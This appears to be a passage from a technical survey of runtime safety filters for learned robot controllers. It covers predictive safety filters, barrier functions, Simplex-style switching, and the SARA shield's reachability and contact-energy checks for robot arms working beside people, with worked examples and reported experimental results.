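Sartaj, Esterle and colleagues (2025), in *Software Engineering for Self-Adaptive Robotics*, list assurance after an adaptation among the field's open problems. Whether a check still works after the controller changes depends partly on what information it uses. Some training methods build safety into a network, but Qin and colleagues note that this guarantee no longer holds when another network replaces it. A filter that predicts only the robot's motion, like the stopping-distance check in the warehouse aisle, works unchanged with a new controller.

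An update can still undermine such a check indirectly. Suppose the new network is larger and shares a computer with the filter, and the delay before braking rises from 0.25 to 0.40 s. At 1.2 m/s, the robot now needs 1.13 m of clearance instead of 0.95 m. A filter still using the old delay would accept 0.95 m, and the robot would stop 2 cm from the obstacle instead of 20 cm. An update might also rescale the units of the network's commands, so that a cap of 1.5 would allow a different physical speed.

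Checks also need updating when the machine or its perception changes. Qin and colleagues give a new gripper as a typical reason for retraining a grasping skill. The gripper also changes the arm's weight and reach, so engineers have to correct the filter's model of the arm. After the *Gunnerus* was lengthened by five metres, any check based on the old hull would have been wrong, even with the same person at the helm. In the Fraunhofer cell, a new version of the skeleton tracker might mistake heads for hands more often than the old one, so engineers would have to measure its errors again. RoboSAPIENS can therefore keep the rules of its Legitimate step fixed, but the digital twin has to change with the machine. If the loop updates the twin with data from a faulty sensor, the same fault can affect both the plan and its test.

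A check that contains a model of the controller becomes outdated when the controller is updated. In the 2022 proposal for two robots carrying a load, if an update taught one robot to turn right, the twins would still predict that both turn left. Proofs about a particular controller have the same limit. Larsen and colleagues intend to verify the TurtleBot's navigation software in advance for many situations, but not necessarily for the adaptations that the loop will make. The harm from an outdated model depends on how its forecasts are used. In Moroncelli and Roveda's CAST-V, the forecast only ranks approved actions, so an outdated model reduces performance. If a check uses the forecast to decide how long it can delay braking, an outdated model can cause a collision.

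Thresholds calibrated on the old controller's behaviour also become unreliable, and this is harder to notice because the monitor keeps working without any error message. Suppose a monitor stops the robot when a network's uncertainty score exceeds a level that only 1% of successful runs reached. A new network might score higher on good runs, so that the monitor stops the robot unnecessarily, or lower on bad runs, so that the monitor misses them. Conformal calibration, which a later section explains, has the same weakness because it assumes that new cases arise in the same way as the calibration cases. Qin and colleagues report a small example from their own software, which did not rebuild a module's record of past rewards after a rollback. The module could therefore be compared with a version that was no longer installed.

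Engineers need data from the new controller to recalibrate its checks, so the controller has to run before all the checks are ready. They can collect the data in simulation, in a fenced cell, or at speeds low enough for the stopping-distance check alone to keep the robot safe. Showing that failures are rarer than one in a thousand takes about 3,000 successful runs, or more than eight hours at ten seconds each.

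Returning to an earlier version is quicker, provided the registry stores that version's thresholds and controller model along with the network. But Qin and colleagues warn that a restored network's performance depends on its surroundings, which may have changed since it was trained. If they have, the stored thresholds would be out of date too.

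## The predictive safety filter

A check that relies only on a model of the machine can still be used when the controller changes. The predictive safety filter, which Kim Wabersich and Melanie Zeilinger developed at ETH Zurich, is a general check of this kind and comes with a mathematical proof. In *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems* (2018), they designed it for reinforcement learning, in which a controller learns by trial and error and will therefore sometimes propose dangerous actions. A longer version, *A predictive safety filter for learning-based control of constrained nonlinear dynamical systems* (2018), later appeared in the journal *Automatica*.

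The filter uses model predictive control, a standard engineering technique. A computer plans a sequence of inputs, such as motor commands, over a short time horizon, carries out the first one, and then plans again from the new state. Engineers normally use this technique to do a task well. Here the learned controller does the task, so the plan only has to keep the machine safe, which is usually an easier problem.

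### The problem the filter solves

At each time step, the filter searches for a sequence of inputs that starts as close as possible to the controller's proposal, breaks no constraint along the way, and ends in a safe state. If the proposed input can begin such a sequence, the filter passes it on unchanged. Otherwise the machine receives the nearest input that can. In its simplest form, which assumes a perfect model, the problem is

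$$\min_{u_{0|k},\,\dots,\,u_{N-1|k}} \lVert u_{\mathcal L}(k) - u_{0|k} \rVert$$

subject to the following conditions for every $i$ from 0 to $N-1$:

$$x_{0|k}=x(k),\qquad x_{i+1|k}=f(x_{i|k},u_{i|k}),\qquad x_{i|k}\in\mathbb X,\qquad u_{i|k}\in\mathbb U,\qquad x_{N|k}\in\mathcal S^t$$

Here $k$ is the current time step and $x(k)$ is the machine's measured state, such as its position and speed. The controller proposes the input $u_{\mathcal L}(k)$, and the double bars measure its distance from the filter's first input, $u_{0|k}$. The plan covers $N$ steps, where $u_{i|k}$ is the planned input at step $i$ and $x_{i|k}$ is the state that the model $f$ predicts for that step. The set $\mathbb X$ contains the states that satisfy the safety constraints, and $\mathbb U$ contains the inputs that the motors can deliver.

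The last condition requires the plan to end in the *terminal set* $\mathcal S^t$. From any state in this set, a simple existing controller can satisfy the constraints forever. For a wheeled robot on a level floor, the terminal set could be all permitted positions where the robot is stopped with its brakes on. Without this condition, a plan could end with the robot on clear floor but moving too fast to avoid the wall ahead.

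Only the first input of the plan reaches the motors. The rest is a backup manoeuvre, which the filter replaces at the next step if it can find a new one.

### Why a safe plan always remains

The proof works by induction. If the filter has a safe plan at one step, it will have one at the next, so a machine that starts with a safe plan will always have one.

Suppose the filter found a plan of $N$ inputs at the previous step and the machine carried out the first. If the model is correct, the machine is now where the plan predicted. The remaining $N-1$ inputs are still a safe plan, because the filter has already checked that they satisfy every constraint and end in the terminal set. The filter now looks for a new full-length plan. If none exists, it looks for a plan one step shorter, and the remainder of the old plan is always such a plan. If the search for a full-length plan keeps failing, the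 horizon keeps shrinking until the machine reaches the terminal set, where the simple controller takes over.

For a robot that can stand still, the full-length search always has a solution, because adding one more step of standing still to the rest of the old plan restores its original length. Wabersich and Zeilinger include the shrinking horizon because they allow terminal sets that the machine may later leave while remaining safe.

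The controller's proposal $u_{\mathcal L}(k)$ appears in the distance that the filter minimises but not in the constraints, so the set of safe plans is the same whether the proposal comes from a network that samples at random, a newly installed version of the controller, or an attacker. The filter always chooses from this set. It never has to predict the controller's next proposal because the backup plan consists of inputs that the filter itself chose. Wabersich and Zeilinger suggest that the same filter could overrule a student driver.

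The proof also holds for any plan that satisfies the constraints, even if it isn't the best one, although a poor plan may change the controller's action more than necessary. The proof does require a safe plan at the start, an accurate measurement of the state, and a correct model. Engineers who update the filter's model while the machine is moving must also ensure that the stored plan is still safe under the new model.

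### A cart approaching a wall

Suppose a cart is 0.60 m from a wall and moving towards it at 1.0 m/s. It can accelerate or brake at up to 2 m/s². The filter runs every 0.1 s and plans ten steps ahead. The terminal set contains every state where the cart is stationary and has not passed the wall. The controller always proposes full acceleration.

The filter checks a proposal by working out where the cart would be after 0.1 s and whether it could still stop from there. The braking distance is $v^2/(2\times 2)$.

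| Check | Acceleration (m/s²) | Speed after 0.1 s (m/s) | Distance left (m) | Braking distance (m) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 1.20 | 0.49 | 0.36 | Accepted |
| Second | 2 | 1.40 | 0.36 | 0.49 | Refused |
| Second | 0.15 | 1.215 | 0.369 | 0.369 | Largest allowed |

The filter finds the value in the last row by looking for the largest acceleration $a$ that satisfies

$$\frac{(1.2+0.1a)^2}{4}\le 0.49-0.12-0.005a$$

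The left side is the braking distance after the step, and the right side is the remaining distance to the wall, which is the current 0.49 m minus the distance the cart travels in 0.1 s. The two sides are equal at $a\approx 0.15$ m/s². At the third check, full braking is the only safe plan left, and the cart stops just as it touches the wall. Engineers would normally add a margin to the constraint.

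A shorter horizon gives the controller less freedom. With a horizon of five steps, the filter would reject even the first proposal. Each step of full braking removes 0.2 m/s, so a cart moving at 1.0 m/s needs all five steps to stop, and the filter would make it brake immediately even if the wall were 100 m away. The earlier filter, which predicted only 0.1 s ahead, accepted actions until it was too late to brake. When the plan has to end in a safe state, a horizon that is too short makes the filter reject safe actions instead of allowing collisions.

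### Allowing for errors in the model

Suppose the brakes are worn and deliver only 1.6 m/s², while the filter's model still uses 2 m/s². The filter accepts the same two actions, which leave the cart 0.369 m from the wall and moving at 1.215 m/s. The cart then brakes as hard as it can and hits the wall at about 0.54 m/s. The next measurement would show that the cart was moving faster than predicted, but the filter could do nothing more because the cart was already braking fully. The filter makes this worse by changing the controller's actions as little as possible, because a controller that keeps pushing towards the wall then brings the cart to the exact limit of what is safe under the model.

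The simplest remedy is to plan with the weakest braking engineers expect. If the filter assumes 1.6 m/s², it still accepts full acceleration at the first check, because the cart would need 0.45 m to stop and would have 0.49 m. At the second check, it makes the cart brake at about 1.0 m/s² or more. If the brakes then deliver the full 2 m/s², the cart can stop 7.5 cm from the wall.

Wabersich and Zeilinger generalise this idea by making the constraints stricter for later steps of the plan, where prediction errors have had more time to build up. Each limit is written as a number that must not exceed 1, and at step $i$ the filter lowers the 1 to $1-\epsilon_i$, where

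$$\epsilon_i=\epsilon\,\frac{1-\sqrt{\rho}^{\,i}}{1-\sqrt{\rho}}$$

The engineers choose $\epsilon$, which sets the size of the first reduction. The number $\rho$, between 0 and 1, describes how slowly feedback could bring the machine back to its planned path. If $\rho$ is near 0, feedback could correct a deviation almost at once, but if it is near 1, deviations persist and the reductions keep adding up.

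Wabersich and Zeilinger tested the method on a simulated pendulum that had to learn to swing up from hanging to upright without going more than 5° past the top. They used $\rho=0.99$, $\epsilon=0.02$ and a 20-step horizon, which made the limits at the end of the plan about 38% stricter. The terminal set shrank from within 30° of hanging straight down to within about 19°. After eight attempts, or about 30 seconds of movement, the pendulum reached the upright position without breaking a limit. Without the filter, the same learning method broke the limits.

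The full filter adds a constraint that allows plans only where the model is accurate enough. The model is statistical and estimates its own error from the data collected so far. When Wabersich and Zeilinger ran a similar pendulum test with only ten data points, all from near the hanging position, the filter allowed only cautious movements, but with 18,000 it allowed a complete swing-up. They also applied the filter to a simulated drone learning to approach a landing spot close to the ground.

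Their theorem guarantees that, for any reduction $\epsilon$, there is a bound on the model's error such that the machine stays within its limits if the first problem has a solution and the actual error stays below the bound. Since the error estimate is statistical, so is the guarantee. In the second pendulum test, the target was a 95% probability of staying within the limits. Failures might not occur independently in one run out of twenty, because a model misled by its data could make the same mistake in run after run. The estimate also assumes that the equations have the right form, so it may miss a type of wear that they don't include.

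Wabersich and Zeilinger acknowledge that the exact bounds in the proof may be difficult to compute. In practice, they chose $\rho$ and $\epsilon$ by simulating many versions of the pendulum that were consistent with the data. The theorem shows that suitable settings exist, but the evidence for a particular choice comes partly from testing. *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics* (Frauenknecht, Kesper and colleagues, 2026) has a similar gap between the proof and the filter used in practice. Its filter, which uses neural networks as its model, broke fewer constraints than an earlier filter of that type, but only in a simplified form that no longer has the formal guarantee.

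The basic filter stops working if an unexpected error leaves the machine in a state with no safe plan. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021) warn in *Predictive control barrier functions* that even minor deviations from the model can cause this. They add a second planning problem with *soft constraints*, which a plan may break for a penalty. This problem always has a solution, which steers the machine back towards states where the original filter works. For the cart with worn brakes, however, the solution would still be full braking, and the cart would hit the wall.

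### Racing cars and computing time

The filter has to solve its optimization problem repeatedly while the machine is moving. *A predictive safety filter for learning-based racing control* (Tearle, Wabersich and colleagues, 2021) tests whether this is feasible on a 1:28-scale racing car on a track 0.80 m wide. The filter planned 60 steps ahead and ran 80 times a second, which left 12.5 ms for each decision. It was paired with a human driver and with a neural network trained by imitation, and it kept the car on the track during aggressive driving.

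Tearle and colleagues made two compromises, so the theorem does not fully cover their experiment. They used soft constraints for the safety limits, so the filter could in principle choose a plan that left the track if every alternative had a higher penalty. They also checked the terminal set by testing 1,000 random starting states. Even if the car stayed safe when started from each one, this would show with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 3 in 1,000 such states are unsafe.

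A late answer does not have to be dangerous, because the machine can carry out the next input of the stored plan, as in the Black-Box Simplex architecture. The result is a false refusal. If every answer is late, the machine follows the stored plan to the terminal set.

A delay left out of the model is more serious, because the machine keeps moving while the filter plans. The filter should therefore plan from the state predicted for the moment the input takes effect. Gao and colleagues warn that delays in perception can also invalidate a guarantee. In *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI*, Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2022) describe a related method that analyses upcoming decisions while the machine is running. Its computing time has no upper limit, so it suits only machines that can safely wait.

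Engineers can reduce the delay by solving the problem in advance and training a neural network to reproduce the answers. The network then needs only one quick calculation, however long the horizon, but the guarantee holds only if the network makes no errors. *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (2026) describes a filter of this kind, tested on a full-size experimental car on a closed course, where a human driver and the filter shared control. The researchers could not compute the car's true set of safe states, so they measured the filter's accuracy against a larger network with more training. That comparison would not reveal mistakes that both networks made.

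### Switching designs and barrier functions

Other safety filters are simpler to run. Wabersich and Zeilinger trace the idea of overriding an untrusted controller to Simplex, a design that Seto and colleagues proposed in 1998. In Simplex, an experimental controller runs the machine, and a safety controller takes over when the machine is about to reach a state from which the safety controller could not recover it. SOTER, a 2019 programming framework for robots, applies this design separately to each untrusted part of the robot's software and switches back to that part when the danger has passed.

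A switching filter, which can only accept full acceleration or switch to full braking, makes the cart's ride less smooth than the predictive filter does. At the second check, the predictive filter lets the cart accelerate at 0.15 m/s², while the switching filter makes it brake, and does so again at the next three checks. By then the cart has slowed to 0.4 m/s and is 17 cm from the wall. At the sixth check, full acceleration is safe again, so the cart speeds up, then brakes again at the seventh.

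This behaviour wastes time but is safe. A switching filter needs very little computation because it simulates one known manoeuvre instead of searching for a plan, but it can use only that manoeuvre. If its only backup is braking, it must block any action that would bring the robot too close to an obstacle to brake in time, even if the robot could steer around it. The predictive filter can find that swerve itself if the horizon is long enough and the swerve ends in the terminal set.

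A *control barrier function* offers a third way to limit the controller. It is a formula $h$ that gives each state a safety margin, which is zero at the edge of the safe region and negative beyond it. The filter lets the margin shrink, but only at a rate proportional to the margin that remains. For the cart, $h$ can be the distance to the wall minus the braking distance:

$$h=d-\frac{v^2}{4},\qquad \frac{dh}{dt}\ge-\alpha h$$

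where $d$ is the distance to the wall and the engineers choose the positive number $\alpha$. For this cart, the rule limits the acceleration to $2\alpha h/v-2$. At the start, $h$ is 0.35 m. With $\alpha=5$ per second, the filter allows an acceleration of 1.5 m/s², which is more cautious than the predictive filter. With $\alpha=10$, it allows full acceleration at the first check and 0.17 m/s² at the second.

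That is slightly more than the safe limit of 0.15 m/s², because the rule applies at the moment of the check and the cart then keeps the same acceleration for 0.1 s. By the next check, the cart is about 1 mm too close to stop in time. A practical version therefore needs a margin for the time between checks.

For the cart, $h$ is easy to find and takes almost no time to evaluate, but finding it is the main difficulty for more complex machines. *Predictive control barrier functions for piecewise affine systems with non-smooth constraints* (2025) explains that it is hard to find a function that keeps a machine safe without ruling out many safe states. Könighofer and colleagues describe a method that uses only simple functions, which are quick to compute but make the filter too cautious.

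Prediction can also enlarge the set of states that the filter accepts. In the 2025 paper's approach, engineers first find a barrier function for a small safe region and a backup controller that works there. The filter then also accepts states from which the backup controller would bring the machine into that region without breaking a constraint on the way. Kim and colleagues review a similar method, in which the margin $h$ is the smallest distance to a violation during a simulated backup manoeuvre. In practice, this method checks a finite number of moments along the manoeuvre, so it could miss a brief violation between them.

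In principle, engineers could compute the complete set of safe states in advance. *Data-Driven Safety Filters*, by Wabersich, Taylor and colleagues, reviews this method, called Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, alongside barrier functions and predictive filters. The method usually divides the possible states into a grid, so the computation grows exponentially with the number of quantities that describe the machine. With 100 values for each quantity, the cart's distance and speed give 10,000 grid points. The ten quantities in Wabersich and Zeilinger's drone model would give $10^{20}$. The predictive filter avoids this computation by examining only plans that start from the machine's current state.

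### When the filter is safe but the robot gets stuck

The proof covers controllers that choose at random, but it does not guarantee that the robot will finish its task. A learned controller may consider several manoeuvres, such as passing an obstacle on the left or on the right. If the filter stays close to one proposed path and an obstacle blocks that path, the robot may stop and never try another.

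Jun and Joa (2026), in *Predictive Safety Filter for Multi-Modal Learned Policies*, give the filter all the options at once. Their controller outputs several candidate paths, each with a weight and a measure of its uncertainty, which together form a probability distribution over paths. The filter searches the paths that satisfy the constraints for the one the distribution makes most likely:

$$\min_{x}\;-\log\sum_{m=1}^{M}\alpha_m\,\mathcal N(x;\mu_m,\Sigma_m)$$

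Here $x$ is a complete path, $M$ is the number of candidates, and $\alpha_m$, $\mu_m$ and $\Sigma_m$ are the weight, central path and spread of candidate $m$. The symbol $\mathcal N$ denotes the normal distribution, or bell curve. If an obstacle makes the controller's preferred manoeuvre a poor choice, the search can move to another without a separate switching rule.

The researchers tested the new filter in 100 simulated parking runs. The controller combined four neural networks, each trained to reach a different parking space. In half of the runs, a wall blocked the side that the controller initially preferred. With plans of 20 steps (two seconds), the new filter got the car to a parking space in all 50 runs with the wall and 49 of the 50 without it. A filter that followed only the most heavily weighted path succeeded in none of the runs with the wall and all 50 without it. A third filter,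 which corrected each path separately and chose the one with the best predicted reward, succeeded in none of the runs with the wall and 17 without it. With all three filters, the car avoided collisions even when it failed to park.

Planning less far ahead made the other two filters much worse. With ten steps, neither completed any runs, while the new filter completed 98 out of 100. With four candidate paths and 20 steps, the new filter took about 80 ms per decision on a desktop computer, just within the simulation's 100 ms time step. The filter that corrected each path separately took 237 ms in the runs with the wall and 351 ms in the others, so it would have been too slow for a real car at that rate.

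Jun and Joa state that their filter does not guarantee that a plan will exist at the next step. It has no terminal set, so the induction proof doesn't apply, and the evidence for its safety is that no collisions occurred in simulation. Staying safe was easier in the simulation than it would be on a real car, because the obstacles did not move and the car could change to any allowed speed in one time step. Since it could brake from its top speed of 3 m/s to a standstill in 0.1 s (30 m/s², or about three times the acceleration of gravity), it would rarely reach a state with no safe plan.

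## Robot arms working beside people

Unlike the stationary obstacles in Jun and Joa's parking simulation, a person next to a robot arm may reach out in any direction at any moment, so a filter for the arm has to predict the person's movements as well as the arm's. Researchers at the Technical University of Munich (TUM) use a filter that calculates everywhere the person could be before the arm has finished braking and checks the arm's motion against all of those places, without guessing what the person intends.

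*A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2024) describes the current version, SARA shield, short for Safe Autonomous human-robot collaboration through Reachability Analysis. Like the other filters that predict only the machine's motion, it needs no information from inside the controller.

### Every place a hand could reach

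The arm in the Munich tests ran one control cycle every 6 ms. In each cycle, the shield takes the next step of the intended motion, adds a braking trajectory that stops the arm along the same path, and checks the combined motion. If the motion passes, the arm carries out the intended step. If not, the arm follows the braking trajectory from the last motion that passed, as in the predictive safety filter.

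The check compares *reachable sets*. The reachable set of a person or robot at time $t$ contains every state they could be in by then:

$$\mathcal X(t)=\{\chi(t;x_0,u,w)\;:\;x_0\in\mathcal X_0,\;u(\tau)\in\mathcal U,\;w(\tau)\in\mathcal W \text{ for all } \tau\le t\}$$

Here $\chi$ is the state reached by starting at $x_0$ and moving according to $u$ under disturbances $w$. The set $\mathcal X_0$ contains all starting states consistent with the measurements, $\mathcal U$ contains all permitted movements, and $\mathcal W$ contains all disturbances up to a stated size.

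For a hand, the permitted movements are all velocities up to 1.6 m/s in any direction. In the simplest version, the space that the hand could occupy is therefore a ball around its measured position, with radius

$$r(t)=r_{\text{hand}}+\delta+1.6\,(t+\Delta)$$

where $r_{\text{hand}}$ is the size of the hand, $\delta$ the largest measurement error and $\Delta$ the measurement delay. The ball grows by 16 cm every tenth of a second. The arm's set is much thinner, because the shield knows the planned path and has to allow only for small deviations from it.

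Computers usually cannot calculate exact reachable sets, so the shield uses simple shapes that are certain to contain them. It encloses each robot link and each body part in a capsule, a cylinder with rounded ends, because it can check very quickly whether two capsules overlap. An oversized capsule can cause the shield to refuse a safe motion, but not to accept an unsafe one.

### How far a hand travels while the arm brakes

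An older experiment gives realistic braking times. Svarny, Tesar and colleagues (2019), in *Safe physical HRI*, used a KUKA arm whose tip moved at up to 1 m/s. They allowed 0.1 s for the system to react and 0.43 s for the arm to stop. In that time a hand moving at 1.6 m/s covers

$$1.6\times(0.1+0.43)\approx 0.85\ \text{m}$$

The arm also moves about 0.31 m towards the hand before it stops, if it slows at a constant rate. A rule that forbids all contact with a moving arm therefore requires about 1.16 m of clearance, plus allowances for measurement error and the size of the hand. Someone assembling parts at the same table would rarely be that far away.

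The distance is shorter when the arm is moving slowly, because the arm needs less time to stop. *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm and Althoff, 2022) used this in an earlier shield, which continually recomputes the reachable sets and stops the arm just before a person could touch it. In simulations with recorded human movements, the shield also helped the arm learn, because fewer training runs ended early in a collision.

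SARA shield reduces the distance further by permitting gentle contact. The arm must slow to a harmless speed by the time a hand could reach it, but it does not always have to stop.

### Clamped or free

Like the Fraunhofer cell, the shield distinguishes a hand that can move away from one that is trapped against something. Studies that Thumm and colleagues cite found that sharp or edged tools cause critical skin injuries at impact speeds 5 to 20 times higher when the hand is free than when it is clamped.

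For every robot link $i$, body part $j$ and short time interval in the combined motion, the shield requires

$$\underbrace{\mathcal O^r_i\cap\mathcal O^h_j=\varnothing}_{\text{no contact possible}}\;\;\vee\;\;\underbrace{\left(\text{free}_{ij}\wedge T_i<T^{\text{free}}_{ij}\right)}_{\text{gentle free contact}}\;\;\vee\;\;\underbrace{\left(\neg\,\text{free}_{ij}\wedge T_i<T^{\text{clamp}}_{ij}\right)}_{\text{very gentle clamping}}$$

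The sets $\mathcal O^r_i$ and $\mathcal O^h_j$ are the spaces the link and the body part could occupy during the interval. $T_i$ is the kinetic energy the link could bring to a contact, and the two thresholds are the injury limits for that body part and that shape of link. The symbols $\vee$, $\wedge$ and $\neg$ mean "or", "and" and "not". If any interval fails, the shield rejects the whole motion, even if the arm would be slow enough a moment later.

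The shield has to prove that a contact is free, and otherwise treats it as clamping. It can rule out clamping against a table in any of three ways:

- The body part cannot reach the table during the interval.
- The gap between the link and the table is wider than the body part. The shield uses body measurements that 95% of people do not exceed, so someone has to tell the system about an unusually large user.
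- Every point on the link is moving away from the table. Checking only the nearest point would not be enough, because one end of a rotating link can swing down while the other rises.

The shield applies similar tests to pairs of robot links, which could pinch a hand between them. It also checks for body parts that might touch each other, because a gap too wide to trap one hand could trap two stacked hands. In that case, the shield adds their thicknesses and uses the lower of their clamping limits.

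The energy limits, in joules, vary a great deal:

| Body part | Blunt surface, clamped or free | Edge, clamped | Edge, free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.375 |
| Upper arm | 1.5 | 0.02 | 0.2 |
| Chest | 1.6 | 0.02 | 0.2 |
| Face | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.11 |

A 100 g apple has about 0.49 J after falling half a metre, and 0.02 J after falling 2 cm.

The blunt limits come from a 2024 final draft of ISO 10218-2, the international safety standard for industrial robot applications. Most of the limits for edges come from laboratory injury tests, and Thumm and colleagues assume that human skin behaves like the dew claws used as a substitute. The limit for a free hand is 2.0 J for a wedge-shaped tool but only 0.49 J for a blunt one, because the wedge limit is based on injury, while the standard's blunt limit is more cautious. A wedge contact that passes the check might therefore still hurt.

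To see what the limits mean for speed, suppose the arm has an effective mass of 4.26 kg, which is how heavy it seems to whatever it hits. Thumm and colleagues calculated this value for one contact point on their own arm, a Schunk LWA 4P. Since kinetic energy is $\tfrac12 mv^2$, an edged gripper could touch a free hand at about 0.42 m/s but a clamped one at only 0.10 m/s. With the KUKA arm's braking times, the clearance required at full speed would be roughly:

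| Rule for an edged gripper near a hand | Permitted contact speed (m/s) | Time to slow down, including reaction (s) | Hand travel (m) | Clearance needed (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No contact with a moving arm | 0 | 0.53 | 0.85 | 1.16 |
| Clamping possible | 0.10 | 0.49 | 0.78 | 1.09 |
| Contact certain to be free | 0.42 | 0.35 | 0.56 | 0.84 |

Most of the gain comes from proving that the hand is free. The real shield is somewhat stricter than this calculation because it counts the energy of every joint that moves the link, regardless of the contact's direction.

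### Why 0.25 m/s is not always safe

The draft ISO standard also includes a much simpler rule that treats any contact as safe if the robot moves slower than 0.25 m/s. Thumm and colleagues object that the rule ignores the robot's mass and works only for blunt surfaces.

At 0.25 m/s, an arm with an effective mass of 4.26 kg carries 0.13 J of energy. That is well below the 0.49 J limit for a blunt contact with a hand, but slightly above the 0.11 J limit for the face and more than six times the limit for a hand clamped by an edge. At the same speed, an arm with an effective mass of 16 kg would also exceed the hand's blunt-contact limit. The 0.25 m/s rule is therefore reasonable for a light, blunt arm that cannot reach anyone's head, but it doesn't guarantee safety for robots in general.

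Another method in the standard calculates contact forces using half the robot's total mass as the mass involved in the collision. Thumm and colleagues cite experiments showing that this is wrong, because the effective mass depends on the arm's pose and the direction of contact.

### How much work the arm still does

Thumm and colleagues also measured how much of its motion the arm could complete. Six volunteers each spent three minutes on each of five tasks inside the arm's workspace. They stacked blocks at set positions, built towers, solved a puzzle, drove in screws with an Allen key and assembled modules of a robot. The arm stood still while a motion-capture system recorded the volunteers.

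The researchers then replayed these 30 recordings in simulation. Under each of several safety methods, a simulated arm moved back and forth between two places on the tabletop, as if picking up and putting down objects. The table shows the arm's progress under each method as a percentage of its progress with no safety method. These figures are for a blunt tool.

| Method | Progress | Provably safe under the researchers' assumptions? |
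|---|---|---|
| Stop when anyone is within 1.17 m of the arm's base | 6.8% | Yes |
| Never exceed 0.25 m/s | 38.5% | No |
| Reachability check that forbids all contact | 59.2% | Yes |
| Slow to 0.25 m/s when anyone is within 0.73 m of the base | 64.5% | No |
| Limit speed by effective mass, assuming the person stands still | 83.4% | No |
| SARA shield, treating every possible contact as clamping | 82.3% | Yes |
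| SARA shield | 92.6% | Yes |

The fixed stop zone did badly partly because of the tasks. People who work inside the arm's workspace are nearly always within 1.17 m of its base. The result would be different in a cell that people enter only occasionally. Comparing SARA shield with the method that forbids all contact is more informative, because both use reachable sets and the same assumption about human speed. Permitting gentle contact raised progress from 59.2% to 82.3%, and distinguishing free contact from clamping raised it to 92.6%. With sharp tools, SARA shield still reached 92.5%, since most possible contacts were free. A check took 0.41 ms on average, well within a 6 ms cycle.

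People might move differently beside a moving arm than beside a stationary one, so the researchers repeated the comparison live, using the limits for an edged tool. With SARA shield, the arm made 93.7% of the progress it would have made unshielded, compared with 55.9% under the method that forbids all contact. The unshielded figure again came from simulation, because running the arm without protection next to a person would have been dangerous. The contact-free method often stopped the arm and waited for the person to move away, while SARA shield usually slowed it only slightly.

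### Measuring the impacts

These results show that the shield permits a lot of movement, but they don't show that its energy limits work. To test the limits, the researchers had the arm collide with instruments.

For clamping, they used a Pilz force-measuring device that imitates the stiffness of different body parts. They converted each energy limit $T$ into a force limit with a formula from the draft standard:

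$$F=\sqrt{2KT}$$

where $K$ is the stiffness of the body part. Because of the square root, cutting the energy to a quarter only halves the force. They measured four tool shapes against five body parts, five times each, and none of the 100 measurements exceeded its limit.

SARA shield controls only the initial impact. Without a separate reaction to release a trapped hand, the arm could make gentle contact and then keep squeezing. In the tests, a force sensor on the end of the arm triggered such a reaction within 0.1 s.

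In the free-contact tests, the arm hit a pendulum that could swing away. The researchers calculated the pendulum's energy from its weight and how high it rose. They tried five energy limits between 0.1 and 0.7 J and pendulums weighing from 1.1 to 6.1 kg, about the range of effective masses from a hand to a whole arm. The pendulum's energy stayed below the limit in every case.

This is weaker evidence than the force measurements. A perfectly elastic collision transfers all of the arm's energy only if the pendulum's mass matches the arm's effective mass, and a 1.1 kg pendulum would receive about two thirds of it. The collisions also probably weren't perfectly elastic. At higher speeds, the pendulum received much less energy than the limit allowed, and Thumm and colleagues suggest that their assumption of elastic contact may be wrong. Energy that deforms material doesn't add to the pendulum's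 swing, and in a real accident that material would include skin.

### What has to be true about the person and the arm

The proof relies on three main assumptions: the system can measure a person's pose with limited error and delay, no body part approaches the robot faster than 1.6 m/s, and the arm follows its planned path with limited error.

The assumption about pose is the hardest to meet outside a laboratory. The experiments used a motion-tracking system, which is far more accurate than an ordinary camera. Thumm and colleagues say that laser scanners or depth cameras could supply the measurements. The mathematics allows this, because if a camera's error never exceeds 10 cm, the shield can add 10 cm to each body part. But a camera may also fail to see a hand behind the arm, or mistake a sleeve for something else, and a larger margin doesn't help if the system hasn't detected the hand at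 all. Svarny and colleagues, who tracked people with a depth camera, arranged their workspace to keep objects from blocking the view. They also discarded body points in which the software had less than 60% confidence, since many were false detections. They noted in 2019 that such tracking had no safety rating.

The collision tests do not address this problem, because the researchers entered the position of the body part by hand. The tests show that the arm slows down enough when the shield has the person's correct position. Thumm and colleagues did not test how often a camera-based version would get that position wrong. Later methods use data to estimate the error in predicting people's movements, and give a statistical bound instead of a fixed one.

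The limit of 1.6 m/s comes from a machinery standard, and Svarny and colleagues describe it as a default walking speed. A hand can move faster than a person walks. If someone grabbed at a falling part at 2.5 m/s, their hand would cover 0.87 m in the 0.35 s of the earlier example, 31 cm more than the shield allows for. Raising the limit would fix this, but the arm would have to slow down more often.

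The arm's path-following error is easier to check because engineers can test the arm before people work near it. Earlier research has proved bounds on this error, but for a different controller from the one in these experiments. Wear or an unexpected load could still push the error over the bound.

The researchers also assume that people do not actively move into a harmful contact, so the shield counts the arm's energy but not the person's. According to the standard, a hand has an effective mass of 0.6 kg, so at 1.6 m/s it has about 0.77 J of energy. That is twice the limit for hitting an edge, even if the robot is standing still. The shield protects people from the robot's movement, but a stationary blade needs a guard to protect someone who swings a hand into it.

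The shield also needs a correct map of tables, walls and other fixed objects that could trap someone. If a colleague parks a heavy trolley next to the arm and nobody updates the map, the shield may classify a clamping contact as free and allow almost 19 times too much energy for an edged tool near a hand. The energy limits also depend on the tool's shape. A learned controller that can pick up any object could invalidate them by picking up a screwdriver with a blunt gripper, even if the arm's speed stays the same.

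### Using the check with learned policies

The arm in the 2024 study followed a simple programmed motion. Several of the same researchers later applied the method to policies that learn from human demonstrations. In *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (2025), Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues tested diffusion policies and SmolVLA, a small vision-language-action model, on a Franka FR3 arm.

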